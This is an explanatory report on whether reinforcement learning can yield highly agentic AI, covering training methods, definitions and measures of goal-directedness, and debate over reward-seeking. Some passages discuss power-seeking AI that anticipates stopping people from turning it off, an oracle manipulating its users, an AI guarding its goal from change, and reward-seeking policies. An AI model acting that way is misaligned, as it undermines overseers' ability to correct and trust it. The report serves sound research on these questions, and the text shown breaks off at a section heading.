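# Can reinforcement learning produce highly agentic AI? Technical limits and human prevention

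## The question, and what reinforcement learning is

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a way of training a computer system by reward. The system acts and receives a numerical score for the result, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers have applied the method to games and robots for decades. Since late 2024, AI companies have also applied it heavily to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One of their aims is to produce AI agents, which take a goal from a user and work out and carry out the steps themselves.

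Some people expect reinforcement learning (RL) systems to fall well short of being highly agentic. A highly agentic system is able and disposed to pursue a goal over a long time in unfamiliar settings, making plans and working around obstacles without step-by-step human direction. This definition is precise enough to state the dispute, but it needs sharpening before anyone can measure a system against it.

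### Two claims in one

"Will not" covers two different predictions. The first is that a technical limit will keep anyone from building highly agentic systems at an affordable cost, even if nobody tries to stop them. The second is that a social limit will prevent it, because people or institutions will decide not to build such systems, not to release them, or not to give them freedom to act.

Technical limits and human prevention tend to come up in different conversations. On the technical side, Turner (2023), in *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, warned other AI risk researchers that their field's habit of calling trained systems "agents" doesn't show what the training produces. He considered five pieces of evidence that RL does produce agents and called the first three "not strong". He still leaned, without much confidence, towards thinking that RL can combine a model's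 existing abilities to pursue goals. On the social side, a commenter on the essay *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* expected OpenAI to keep using RL unless legislation stopped it. The commenter thought such legislation highly unlikely, because training a model to follow instructions and give correct answers sounds about as safe as an approach could be.

This report treats technical and social limits separately, mainly because a technical limit holds without anyone enforcing it. If RL cannot produce highly agentic systems at an affordable price, reckless companies and secretive governments will fail along with everyone else, even without inspections. A social limit lasts only as long as everyone able to build such a system keeps declining to, and the number who are able can grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes how cheap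 methods of copying skills from one model to another increasingly let less well-resourced developers build powerful systems.

The two claims also depend on different evidence. A single working example of a highly agentic RL system would refute the technical claim but leave open whether people will permit more of them. A company's decision to hold an agent back supports the social claim and, if anything, counts against the technical one, since there is no need to withhold an agent that does not work. The prediction that there will be no highly agentic RL is right if either limit holds, so anyone who rejects it has to show that both fail. Because either limit is enough, it is easy to switch from one to the other in the middle of an argument.

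### A robot with two battery levels

Sutton and Barto, whose 2018 textbook is the standard introduction to RL, use the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. At each step the robot is in a *state*, which in this simplified example is either high battery or low battery. It then takes an *action*. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also return to its base to recharge. After acting, it receives a *reward*, which is a single number. It gets plus one for each can, minus three if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it, and zero otherwise. Searching finds more cans than waiting but drains the battery, and a search that starts on a low battery may end with a rescue.

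The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. A simple policy for this robot is to search when its battery is high and recharge when it is low. A policy can also give each action a probability, such as a 90% chance of searching. In a language model, the policy is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, the state is roughly the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text.

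What the training tries to increase is the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma), the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the battery is low, waiting brings in one can per step and searching brings in three. A robot that waits for three steps gets rewards of 1, 1 and 1. A robot that recharges and then searches twice without running out of charge gets 0, 3 and 3. With γ at 0.9, the first return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 and the second is 0 + 2.7 + 2.43 = 5.13, so recharging is better. With γ at 0.2, the returns are 1.24 and 0.72, so waiting is better. Recharging brings no reward itself but makes later rewards possible, so a learner has reason to do it only if it gives those later rewards enough weight.

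Like any RL learner, the robot has to try actions, including new ones, and shift its policy towards whatever raised the return. Nobody tells it which action is right, whereas a supervised learning system learns from examples already labelled with the correct response. Sutton and Barto consider trial and error and delayed reward the two features that most distinguish RL.

They also propose that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of such a reward. They call this the reward hypothesis. In their framework, every RL agent has a goal from the outset, because the reward defines the task. Turner's complaint applies here, because a goal in that sense belongs to the training set-up, and what the trained policy contains is a separate question. The card with "high, search; low, recharge" on it does well at collecting cans without representing cans.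 Whether a large network trained on reward ends up with something more like a goal of its own depends on what the training updates do to it, and we cannot infer that from the word "agent".

### Training a language model today

Developers train a language model in stages, and RL comes only after the most expensive one, *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For example, the larger of the two models in the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 series was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026). Pretraining produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge and continues whatever text it receives. During pretraining, the model received no reward, and its outputs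 did not affect what it was given next.

Developers then usually fine-tune the base model on examples of good answers, which is still imitation. The first use of RL on top of this was *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict these preferences as a numerical score, and that score becomes the reward. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how developers build agents, acknowledges that the method works well for making a model follow instructions. It finds the method insufficient for agents, however, because they act over many turns and may receive a reward only at the end. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to the return. Preference training often treats each reply as a separate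 event, so the sum above shrinks to its first term and an early action has no later reward to affect. If language models received only this kind of RL, there would be little reason to expect it to teach long-range planning.

It is no longer the only kind. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model works on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. DeepSeek's method samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each against the group. If the model writes four solutions and one is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Subtracting the average and dividing by the deviation gives the right solution a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then makes the right solution more likely and the wrong ones less likely. No one has to mark the individual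 steps. This follows advice in Sutton and Barto, who would reward a chess program only for winning, because a program rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them and still lose the game.

Models trained like this learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but solving a maths problem still involves only the model's own text. The newest stage of training puts the model in a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act, and rewards it for finishing longer tasks there. On a coding task, the model may open some files, change one, run the program, see an error message and try something else. It gets the reward at the end if the program passes its tests. This is much closer to the can-collecting robot, since each action changes what the model faces next. Sang and colleagues say developers use RL here instead of more imitation because,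 for a task such as writing a research report, having people write out every search and decision would be too expensive. They also acknowledge that a research report has no answer key and that it is hard to define a reward for insight.

DeepSeek combined these methods to train DeepSeek-V4. It first trained separate specialists from the base model, including one each for mathematics, coding and agent work. Each was fine-tuned on examples and then trained with RL. DeepSeek then trained a single model to match the outputs of all the specialists, a technique known as distillation. The released model therefore got its agent skills partly by copying specialists that had learned them through RL.

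Pretraining also matters. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares an early version of its model, pretrained without tool-use examples, with a Qwen base model. After both received the same introductory training as agents, the early version did substantially worse on most agent benchmarks. Adding tool-use examples to pretraining closed much of the gap. RL with verifiable rewards was also more stable and reached a higher level on a model pretrained with such examples than on one pretrained without them. This is one team's comparison of its own models, so it should not carry too much weight. Still, it shows why it is hard to say what RL itself can do in current systems. Their RL builds on a very large amount of earlier learning, so a limit on what reward can teach from nothing may or may not apply to them.

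### How the question arose

The dispute is older than language models. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could remain a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. In a later essay he wrote that a tool and an agent both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, but the tool then displays the result, while the agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought programmers could keep these two steps separate in nearly all software, and that a tool should be the default picture of how general AI would work. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined a similar system, an "oracle" that only answers questions. One of his worries was that it might manipulate the people asking.

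The essayist Gwern Branwen replied to both in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. One of his arguments was economic: people want things done, and a human who approves every step is slow. The other was about intelligence. An agent can do whatever a tool does, since it can always refrain from acting, and a system that chooses which data to look at and how long to think about a problem should learn more from the same resources than one that cannot. But he called RL "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", and only the least bad way to learn to control something complex.

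In 2016 AlphaGo, an RL program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Soon afterwards its successor, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. These programs could work towards a win over a hundred moves or more, but they did so in closed environments with fixed rules and an unambiguous score. How far this counted as agency was debatable. One reply to Turner's essay proposed that an agent must pursue its goal effectively across a large variety of environments, and pointed out that a policy trained in one environment can be useless in another.

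Language models then replaced game-players as the most impressive AI systems. GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023 got most of their ability from predicting text, and it began to seem that very capable AI might arrive without much agency, rather as Karnofsky had pictured. But Branwen added a note to his essay saying he had thought the danger of a tool containing something like an agent was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents. Programmers also began to build agents from these models by wrapping them in scripts that controlled when they planned and when they called a tool. Sang and colleagues judge those early agents rigid and brittle, because a script written in advance handles unexpected situations badly.

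RL returned to prominence with the reasoning models. OpenAI's o1, in late 2024, learned through large-scale RL to reason at length before answering, and DeepSeek's R1 soon showed that rewarding outcomes was enough to produce much of this behaviour. OpenAI's o3 then learned when to use tools while reasoning, and the Chinese company Moonshot trained its K2 on many synthetic examples of tool use, followed by RL. Sang and colleagues describe this as a shift from agents steered by an outside script to agents steered by the trained policy itself. Money and effort also shifted towards training after pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from such training and from extra computation when models are used, and less from size alone. The old question is therefore open again, but RL now starts from a model that has already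 learned a great deal from pretraining.

### The order of judgement

We first need to define "highly agentic" and decide how to measure it, because with a vague definition each side can claim almost any result as support. The technical questions are whether training on reward gives a system goals at all, and how much a system can learn from a signal as sparse as one number at the end of a long task. Agents' results on long tasks, and whether they keep to one aim while they work, bear directly on these questions. Even a firm limit on RL would leave other ways to build an agent, so concluding that highly agentic AI is out of reach requires ruling those out too.

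Prevention is worth studying only to the extent that there is something to prevent, so this report covers it later. That section needs to establish what developers and governments restrict now, and how strongly demand and competition work against those restrictions. The hardest step is using evidence to tell whether a technical limit or a social one explains why some kind of highly agentic system doesn't exist, because the two can look exactly alike from outside.

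## Deciding what counts as highly agentic

AlphaZero planned ahead and chose its moves to win, but it could only play three board games. It is an agent by some definitions but not others. A forecast that RL will never produce real agents may therefore already be false, or may hold for decades, depending on the forecaster's definition.

### From minimal agents to strategic planners

One of the lowest bars for agency comes from philosophy. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, defends calling RL systems agents but not systems that learn from labelled examples. Both kinds of system satisfy the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria for agency, because both learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs. But Butlin argues that only RL is sensitive to the instrumental value of an output, meaning its usefulness for what comes afterwards. A program that labels photographs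 doesn't affect which photograph it gets next, whereas the can-collecting robot changes its next state when it recharges, and training teaches it to exploit this. By this standard, even a robot with a two-line policy seems to qualify as an agent, provided that RL produced the policy. Butlin's argument therefore challenges the claim that RL cannot produce agents of any kind, but it is compatible with doubting that RL will produce *highly* agentic systems.

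Undemanding definitions of agency can also give odd results. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint mostly by researchers at the company Semarx, sets three conditions. The system's state must not fully determine its action, the action must change what happens next, and predicting outcomes from actions must be harder or easier than inferring actions from outcomes. RL controllers for a simulated running robot count as agents under these conditions. But the first condition excludes a chess program that always plays the move it rates highest, however far ahead it plans, because its state determines its move. Adding a little random noise would let the program meet that condition.

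In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, since it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It slips and ends up on the opposite side 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left gets it 30% of the time. If the odds change so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, the two figures swap. A mouse that is an agent and knows about the change will start going left.

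A thermostat fails this test because it would work exactly as before if an engineer altered the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its design process together pass, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the RL training process as an agent, because training in a changed environment would produce a different policy, but generally not the learned policy, because it is frozen once training ends.

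That verdict fits a simple game-player better than it fits a language model. The language model's network is also frozen, but its input can include information about a change. A coding agent may try a command, read in the error message that the command now works differently, and adjust. The definition does not settle how far frozen language models can adapt like this, so researchers have to measure it.

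The test proposed in reply to Turner's essay is harder to pass. It requires success at a goal across a large variety of unknown environments. AlphaZero fails because its skill is limited to the board games it was trained on. A system that keeps learning after release has a better chance, but it can also fail if it learns badly in situations unlike those it has met. The test sets no conditions on how the system works internally, so a large enough collection of reflexes would pass.

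Carlsmith (2021) focuses on what happens inside the system. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* bases its argument about AI seeking power over people on systems with three properties. The first, *advanced capability*, means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research or persuasion. The other two describe the kind of agency involved. *Agentic planning* means using a model of the world to make plans that serve some objective, and then carrying them out. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and takes it. *Strategic awareness* means that the model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. A strategically aware system could predict what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people turning it off,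 about as well as a person could, and would use that knowledge in its planning.

AlphaGo and AlphaZero are agentic planners by this definition, while thermostats and forest fires are not. AlphaGo has no strategic awareness, because it models only the Go board. Carlsmith did not decide whether AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, qualifies as an agentic planner. It carried out complex strategies over long periods, but he could not tell whether it represented their long-term consequences. A language model that produces an excellent business plan on request is not an agentic planner unless it chose those words to further some objective. A system that can only answer questions may be one, because the definition does not require any particular opportunity to act.

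Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoid drawing a line anywhere. They list four characteristics that come in degrees and that, especially in combination, go with more agency:

- underspecification, or how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it
- directness of impact, or how far its actions affect the world without a human in between
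- goal-directedness, or how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective
- long-term planning, or how far its decisions depend on one another over a long period

This avoids a lot of pointless argument about thresholds. But the list mixes facts about a system with a fact about its surroundings. If a company stops requiring a person to approve each email before an agent sends it, the agent's impact becomes more direct, even though the agent itself hasn't changed.

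### Putting a number on goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned his idea into a quantity, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). To calculate it, we pick a goal the system might have and write it as a utility function U, which gives each outcome a score. We then work out how a system pursuing U would behave at every possible level of competence, assuming as little else about it as we can. MEG is the amount by which the best of these predictions beats a random guess:

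MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the policy we are examining, and the sum runs over all its decisions. For each decision, s is what the system observes, d is the action it takes and n is the number of actions open to it. E is the average over the situations and actions that π produces. The predictions π′ are the "maximum entropy" policies. For each average score that it is possible to get, there is one that gets it while otherwise behaving as randomly as possible. When there is only a single decision, they all have this form:

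π′(d | s) = exp(β · U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β · U(d′, s))

U(d, s) is now the score we expect from action d in situation s, and the sum in the denominator covers every available action d′. β stands for competence. When β is zero, the policy chooses at random, and as β grows, the policy chooses the best action more reliably.

MacDermott and colleagues also use a mouse, but without ice. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The suspected goal is getting the cheese, scored +1 for success and −1 for failure. The best-fitting prediction also gives the mouse an 80% chance of going towards the cheese. This requires β = ln 2, because exp(ln 2) is 2, exp(−ln 2) is 0.5, and 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The average log-probability that this prediction gives to the mouse's moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about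 −0.50. For a coin flip it is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, about 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores about 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that chooses at random scores zero.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because MEG is meant to measure how unlikely behaviour is to be accidental, and consistently missing the cheese is not accidental. They add that anyone who dislikes this result can make the score negative in such cases.

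The maximum MEG score also grows with the number of decisions. Ten choices between two options allow a score of up to 6.9, so the difference between a chess program's score and a coding agent's might mostly reflect which of them had more decisions to make. The score is also lower when the goal is easy. In a small simulated world where the task was to reach a target area without going over a cliff, a perfect policy's score fell as the target area grew, because more policies would have reached it anyway.

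Applying MEG to a language model is difficult. Someone has to choose which outcomes to look at, and a bad choice makes the score meaningless. If the goal can be anything about the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because "do exactly what it does" predicts it perfectly. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model against the text it writes would not be very insightful. A low score can also mislead, since the system may be pursuing a goal that nobody thought to test. The calculation requires running many policies in the same environment, and the experiments so far are very small. MEG is useful mainly for making the claim "this system has goal X" precise enough to be proved false, but it doesn't yet give us a score for any commercial agent.

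### Separating effort from skill

Suppose the mouse that scored 0.19 has a poor sense of smell. It may be doing everything it can to get the cheese, but MEG gives it the same score as a mouse that smells the cheese perfectly well and often doesn't bother. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object to this and similar measures because they mix up goal-directedness with capability. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use whatever resources and capabilities one has to achieve a given goal, and measure it like this:

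GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model can measure the blocks, but each measurement is off by a random amount, so measuring several times gives a better estimate. As an invented example, suppose two randomly chosen blocks make a tower of 15 cm. A model that measures well could reach 18 cm but stops measuring early and builds 17 cm, so its GD is 2/3. A model that measures badly could reach at most 16.5 cm and builds a tower of that height, so its GD is 1, which makes it more goal-directed than the first model even though its tower is shorter.

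It is hard to find out what a model could have done. Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately, for example by asking only for the height of one block, and then simulated how the model would have done on the whole task had it applied the same skill. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a tower to order but did no better than the others when it also had to decide which tower to build. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling models to "really go for it" helped, but they still fell well short of their full abilities.

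The models ranked in much the same order on each task, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. But every task involved only a handful of blocks, and the method assumes that a model can work out how to combine the small skills. The study also left out the reasoning models of the time because they often made up the environment's responses. Its results are therefore poor evidence about today's agents, which have had far more RL. The finding that a language model can have a skill without fully using it, and that researchers can measure the gap, should still hold.

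Even when evaluators account for a system's skill, its behaviour can leave its goal unclear. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, navigate grid mazes. When it needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door and left the key, which now had no use, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards it. The model could have wanted the key, but it could equally have been following a habit from training text, in which keys tend to matter, or have misunderstood the task. The researchers also recovered a rough map of the model's position and the goal's from its internal activity. They think evaluators will need this kind of inspection as well as behavioural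 tests. It is much harder to do in an office than in a maze, where the researcher already knows what the map should look like.

### Whether agency is one thing

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, reject the assumption behind all of this, that agency is a property a system can have more or less of. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and sometimes to machines, in particular social settings. On this view, two observers can disagree about whether a chatbot is an agent without either having measured wrongly. They criticise Chan and colleagues for writing about "increasing agency", and quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn's view that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". They also see a motive for the language, because if the public accepts that a product is an agent, blame for what it does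 can shift from the company that built it to an opaque neural network.

The point about blame seems right to me and doesn't depend on the rest of the argument. A company that sells an "agent" has chosen its permissions, training and customers, and the word makes those choices easier to overlook. The claim about measurement is weaker. Whether a system can finish a week's work that nobody has broken into steps doesn't depend on who is observing it, and we could ask the question without using the word "agent". Their account works best for a system's freedom to act, which people do give it.

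Another reason to doubt that agency is one thing is that machines may have some of the abilities it involves without the others. In people, the abilities to form a goal, plan for it and notice when the plan is failing usually come together, so a single word covers them all. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) therefore describes each agent by a profile of seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A sponge larva can swim towards light, dodge immediate threats and find a place to anchor on a reef, but it cannot plan. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn a map of a room and start itself when the floor is dusty. Chai and Railton see no good reason to deny that both have some claim to being agents, as long as we keep their limits in mind.

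They still think the seven capacities belong together as a "functional kind". A system that combines them can, for example, pursue a goal over time while circumstances change. This is a reasonable answer to the sceptics. It gives us grounds for studying the capacities together, but also means that progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the others.

### Three scores for three systems

Three properties are worth scoring separately when judging predictions about RL. *Capability* is what a system can do when it tries and nothing stops it. *Goal-directedness* is how far the pursuit of some outcome explains its behaviour. *Granted autonomy* is how much people let it do without approval. In Chai and Railton's list, "autonomy" instead means a capacity to operate without outside control, which a system can have without being permitted to use it.

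In the working definition of a highly agentic system, "able" refers to capability and "disposed" to goal-directedness. "Without step-by-step human direction" has to mean that the system can manage without such direction, whether or not people let it. Otherwise any company could make its system less agentic by adding an approval button, and a social limit would count as a technical one by definition. The working definition is far more demanding than Butlin's. It does not require Carlsmith's strategic awareness, because that bears more on how dangerous an agent would be than on whether it can finish a long job.

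The scores below are rough judgements.

| System | Capability | Goal-directedness | Granted autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program such as AlphaZero | Superhuman, but only in a few board games | High, towards winning | Complete on the board, none beyond it |
| Chatbot | Broad | Moderate, and different from model to model | Low, since a person decides what to do with each answer |
| Coding agent that works for hours | Broad, including long tasks with tools | Moderate to high while on a task, but hard to verify | Moderate to high, depending on the user's settings |

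The chess program plays very well and consistently pursues one goal, but it isn't highly agentic because it can't act in unfamiliar settings. The coding agent is the only serious candidate of the three. How strong a candidate it is depends largely on its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

The chatbot and the coding agent may well be the same network, with one behind a chat window and the other in a scaffold with tools. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) notes that a chatbot that writes malicious code often does harm only once a person runs the code, while an agent could hack a website directly. The tools do expand what the system can do, but much of the gap in the last column comes from a decision about where in the process to put a person.

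This is why limits on an AI system's autonomy are poor evidence that it lacks capability. Suppose a firm makes its coding agent ask permission before every command, and an engineer approves four hundred commands in a week. The firm's records would show a system that never acts on its own. If the firm then dropped the rule, the agent might finish the next job or make a mess of it, but its capability would be the same as before. The firm can test that capability by letting the agent run without approvals in a sealed copy of its systems, where mistakes do no harm. The number of firms that let their agents run freely reflects caution, habit and legal worries as well as the agents' ability.

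Letting a system act without supervision also doesn't reliably show that it is highly agentic. People have let thermostats control their heating unsupervised for decades, because a thermostat's mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct. Other systems need autonomy because there is no time to consult a person. Chai and Railton note that a driverless car has to avoid an accident without consulting anyone, so it needs considerable autonomy just to be on the road.

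Withholding autonomy can reduce capability, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. According to Chai and Railton, AlphaZero's developers argued that its play improved as they removed human input from its training. If the same holds for work in the real world, agents that people always supervise closely may learn less than they could have. Such agents would fail a fair test of capability because of a human decision, but the failure would look like a technical limit.

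## Testing whether training on reward creates goals

Training on reward could give a language model goals of its own, or only a more elaborate version of the can-collecting robot's two-line rule. The result depends on how reward changes the network, which is easiest to see in a single training step.

### One training step

Developers mostly train language models on reward with *policy-gradient* methods. In the simplest of these, each step follows the rule

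θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ (theta) is the policy's full set of adjustable numbers, a is the action the policy took in state s, and G is the return that followed. ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to change those numbers to make that action more likely in that state. α (alpha) is a small number that keeps the step short. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on what trained systems might come to want, says the rule reinforces an action "proportional to the return".

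Suppose the robot's battery is low and it can either recharge or wait. Its policy has one number for each action, h₁ for recharging and h₂ for waiting. The probability of recharging is exp(h₁) / (exp(h₁) + exp(h₂)). Both numbers start at zero, so the probability is 50%. The robot recharges and, as in the earlier example with γ at 0.9, gets a return of 5.13. For this policy, the direction of change is +0.5 for h₁ and −0.5 for h₂. With α at 0.1, h₁ rises to about +0.26 and h₂ falls to about −0.26 (0.1 × 5.13 × 0.5), and the probability of recharging rises to 63%.

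If the robot had waited, its return of 2.71 would have raised the probability of waiting to 57%. Trying either action makes it more likely, but recharging gets a larger increase, so over many tries the robot comes to favor it. Developers usually subtract an average from the return first, as DeepSeek does with its groups of answers. The average of these two returns is 3.92, which gives waiting a score of −1.21, so trying it would make it less likely.

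The robot never observes the 5.13, which only sets the size of the step. After the step, only the changed probability remains. Nothing in the formula adds a desire for high returns. In a neural network, the same step adjusts billions of numbers at once. If the network recharged because it recognised the charging base, the update will probably strengthen both the recognition and the tendency to act on it.

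### Turner's two arguments

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that RL will probably not produce "reward optimizers". He uses this term for systems that reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

One of Turner's examples is an AI that puts rubbish in a bin. Each time it succeeds, its trainer presses a button that triggers an update. The network is presumably processing rubbish and bins at that moment, so the updates strengthen its ways of dealing with them. The AI may later learn what the button does, but Turner sees no reason why it would then want to press it, because no earlier update strengthened acting to get updates. If the AI already steers towards a tidy room, it has a reason not to press the button, since pressing it would train the AI to press buttons instead of tidying.

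Turner first described reward as strengthening the computations that led to it, but later withdrew this claim as not true in general. The update makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, through whatever change to the network achieves that. So the story about rubbish and bins is a plausible guess about what happens inside the network, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

Turner argues that training can favour policies that score highly without producing policies that try to score highly. He points out that evolution favoured creatures that spread their genes, but most people don't aim to spread their genes. He also imagines a task in which the agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, which is the only red object around. Training then favours reaching red objects as strongly as it favours seeking reward. This weakens the argument that selecting for high scores should produce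 reward-seeking, but it also means that high scores in training cannot rule out reward-seeking.

Textbooks contain proofs that some RL algorithms will find the policy with the highest return. Turner points out that those proofs need conditions that don't hold outside small problems. If they did hold, anyone who would find cocaine extremely rewarding would inevitably travel across the world to take it. A real robot would soon destroy itself if it tried every possible action, so its training has to leave most actions untried, possibly including pressing its own reward button.

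Turner's argument is about which goals RL creates, though his title could be misread as saying that it creates none. He even assumes that a trained system could care about tidy rooms enough to protect that goal from change. An AI that gets rubbish into the bin from many starting positions, and finds another way when a chair blocks its path, would score well on the tests of goal-directedness in the previous section. His argument therefore doesn't support the view that RL will fall short of strong agency.

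In a 2023 essay on the word "agent", Turner asked why, in the same network, updates from reward should build planning when updates from predicting text do not. Researchers were already calling RL policies agents by 1995, before anyone trained today's large networks, so the name isn't evidence that RL creates agents. RL can also strengthen behaviour that nobody can demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot, but Turner considered this weak evidence because it might only mean that RL provides feedback in more situations.

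One commenter on the essay gave a better reason to expect a difference. Training on text checks every prediction, which leaves the network little room to do anything except predict well. RL often checks only the final result, so the network can reach it in any way that works. The network also has to learn steps that are useful only for what they make possible later. If it represents the result it is heading for, it could reuse that representation across many such steps. This makes goals more likely but not necessary. The can-collecting robot learns to recharge because that lets it collect more cans later, but it still learns only a two-line rule.

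Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse*, consider the opposite view, that RL produces a collection of competing habits, each triggered by certain situations. The idea comes from *model-free* RL, in which the training method does not build a model of how the environment works. They reply that "model-free" describes how the policy changes during training, not how the finished policy picks its actions. A network could learn to plan internally because planning earns reward, and planning copes with new situations better than habits do. This seems right, but it only establishes that RL could produce planning, and how often it does is an empirical question.

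### Learners that model the world and keep learning

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his argument about reward to model-free policy-gradient methods. In *model-based* RL, by contrast, the system learns to predict the results of its actions and uses the predictions to compare plans. It needs some way to score the plans, and what it learned from reward is the natural candidate. Turner accepts that a system does optimize reward if it explicitly searches for the plan with the most reward.

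In the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Seth Herd argues that this limit excludes the most important cases. He says people are model-based learners at least some of the time, especially when they make important decisions. He expects highly capable AI built around RL to pursue reward even more than people do, unless its designers take great care to prevent it. If he is right about people, there is also some tension in Turner's essay, which uses a person learning to like pizza to explain what reward does. Another commenter in the discussion doubts the distinction between model-free and model-based learning, because a model-free method can train a network that learns to run a model-based algorithm internally, and that algorithm might or might not aim at reward.

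In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who researches AI designs modelled on the brain, attributes the skilful behaviour of current language models almost entirely to the fact that people would write something similar in similar circumstances. He expects a future kind of AI to learn as brains do instead, through model-based RL that never stops. Its skilful actions would be parts of plans that past and present rewards had made attractive. On this view, goals are central to how such a system works, and we can learn little about it from the behaviour of today's chatbots.

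*Two notions of a goal* points out that when training has a cut-off, a system first learns from feedback and then, after release, only acts on what it learned. A system that keeps learning, as people do, does both at once. This matters because its goals can keep shifting with whatever its rewards favour, whereas a model that stops learning at release with a slightly wrong goal keeps that goal.

Byrnes's account of current models is also the best argument that RL adds little to them. In his example, which uses partly made-up numbers, an untrained model has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing a hard mathematical proof. Pretraining raises the chance to 0.1%, training on human preferences to 1%, and RL with verifiable rewards to 30%. Pretraining therefore contributes 47 factors of ten, and all later training contributes about 2.5. For this reason, Byrnes describes later training as favouring some of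 the behaviours the model already has over others.

By Byrnes's numbers, pretraining deserves about 95% of the credit, a little less than the 99% he states, but the bigger problem is the scale he uses. A model that finds a proof once in a thousand tries is of little use unless someone checks its work, whereas one that finds it three times in ten might be worth leaving to work on a problem alone. RL could also make a model goal-directed just by favouring some of its existing behaviours over others. Pretraining text includes many people who give up when a program fails and many who keep trying, and RL on coding tasks is likely to favour persistence because it solves more tasks. Byrnes acknowledges that his rule of thumb may stop holding if developers do enough RL.

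### Why a predictor ignores consequences

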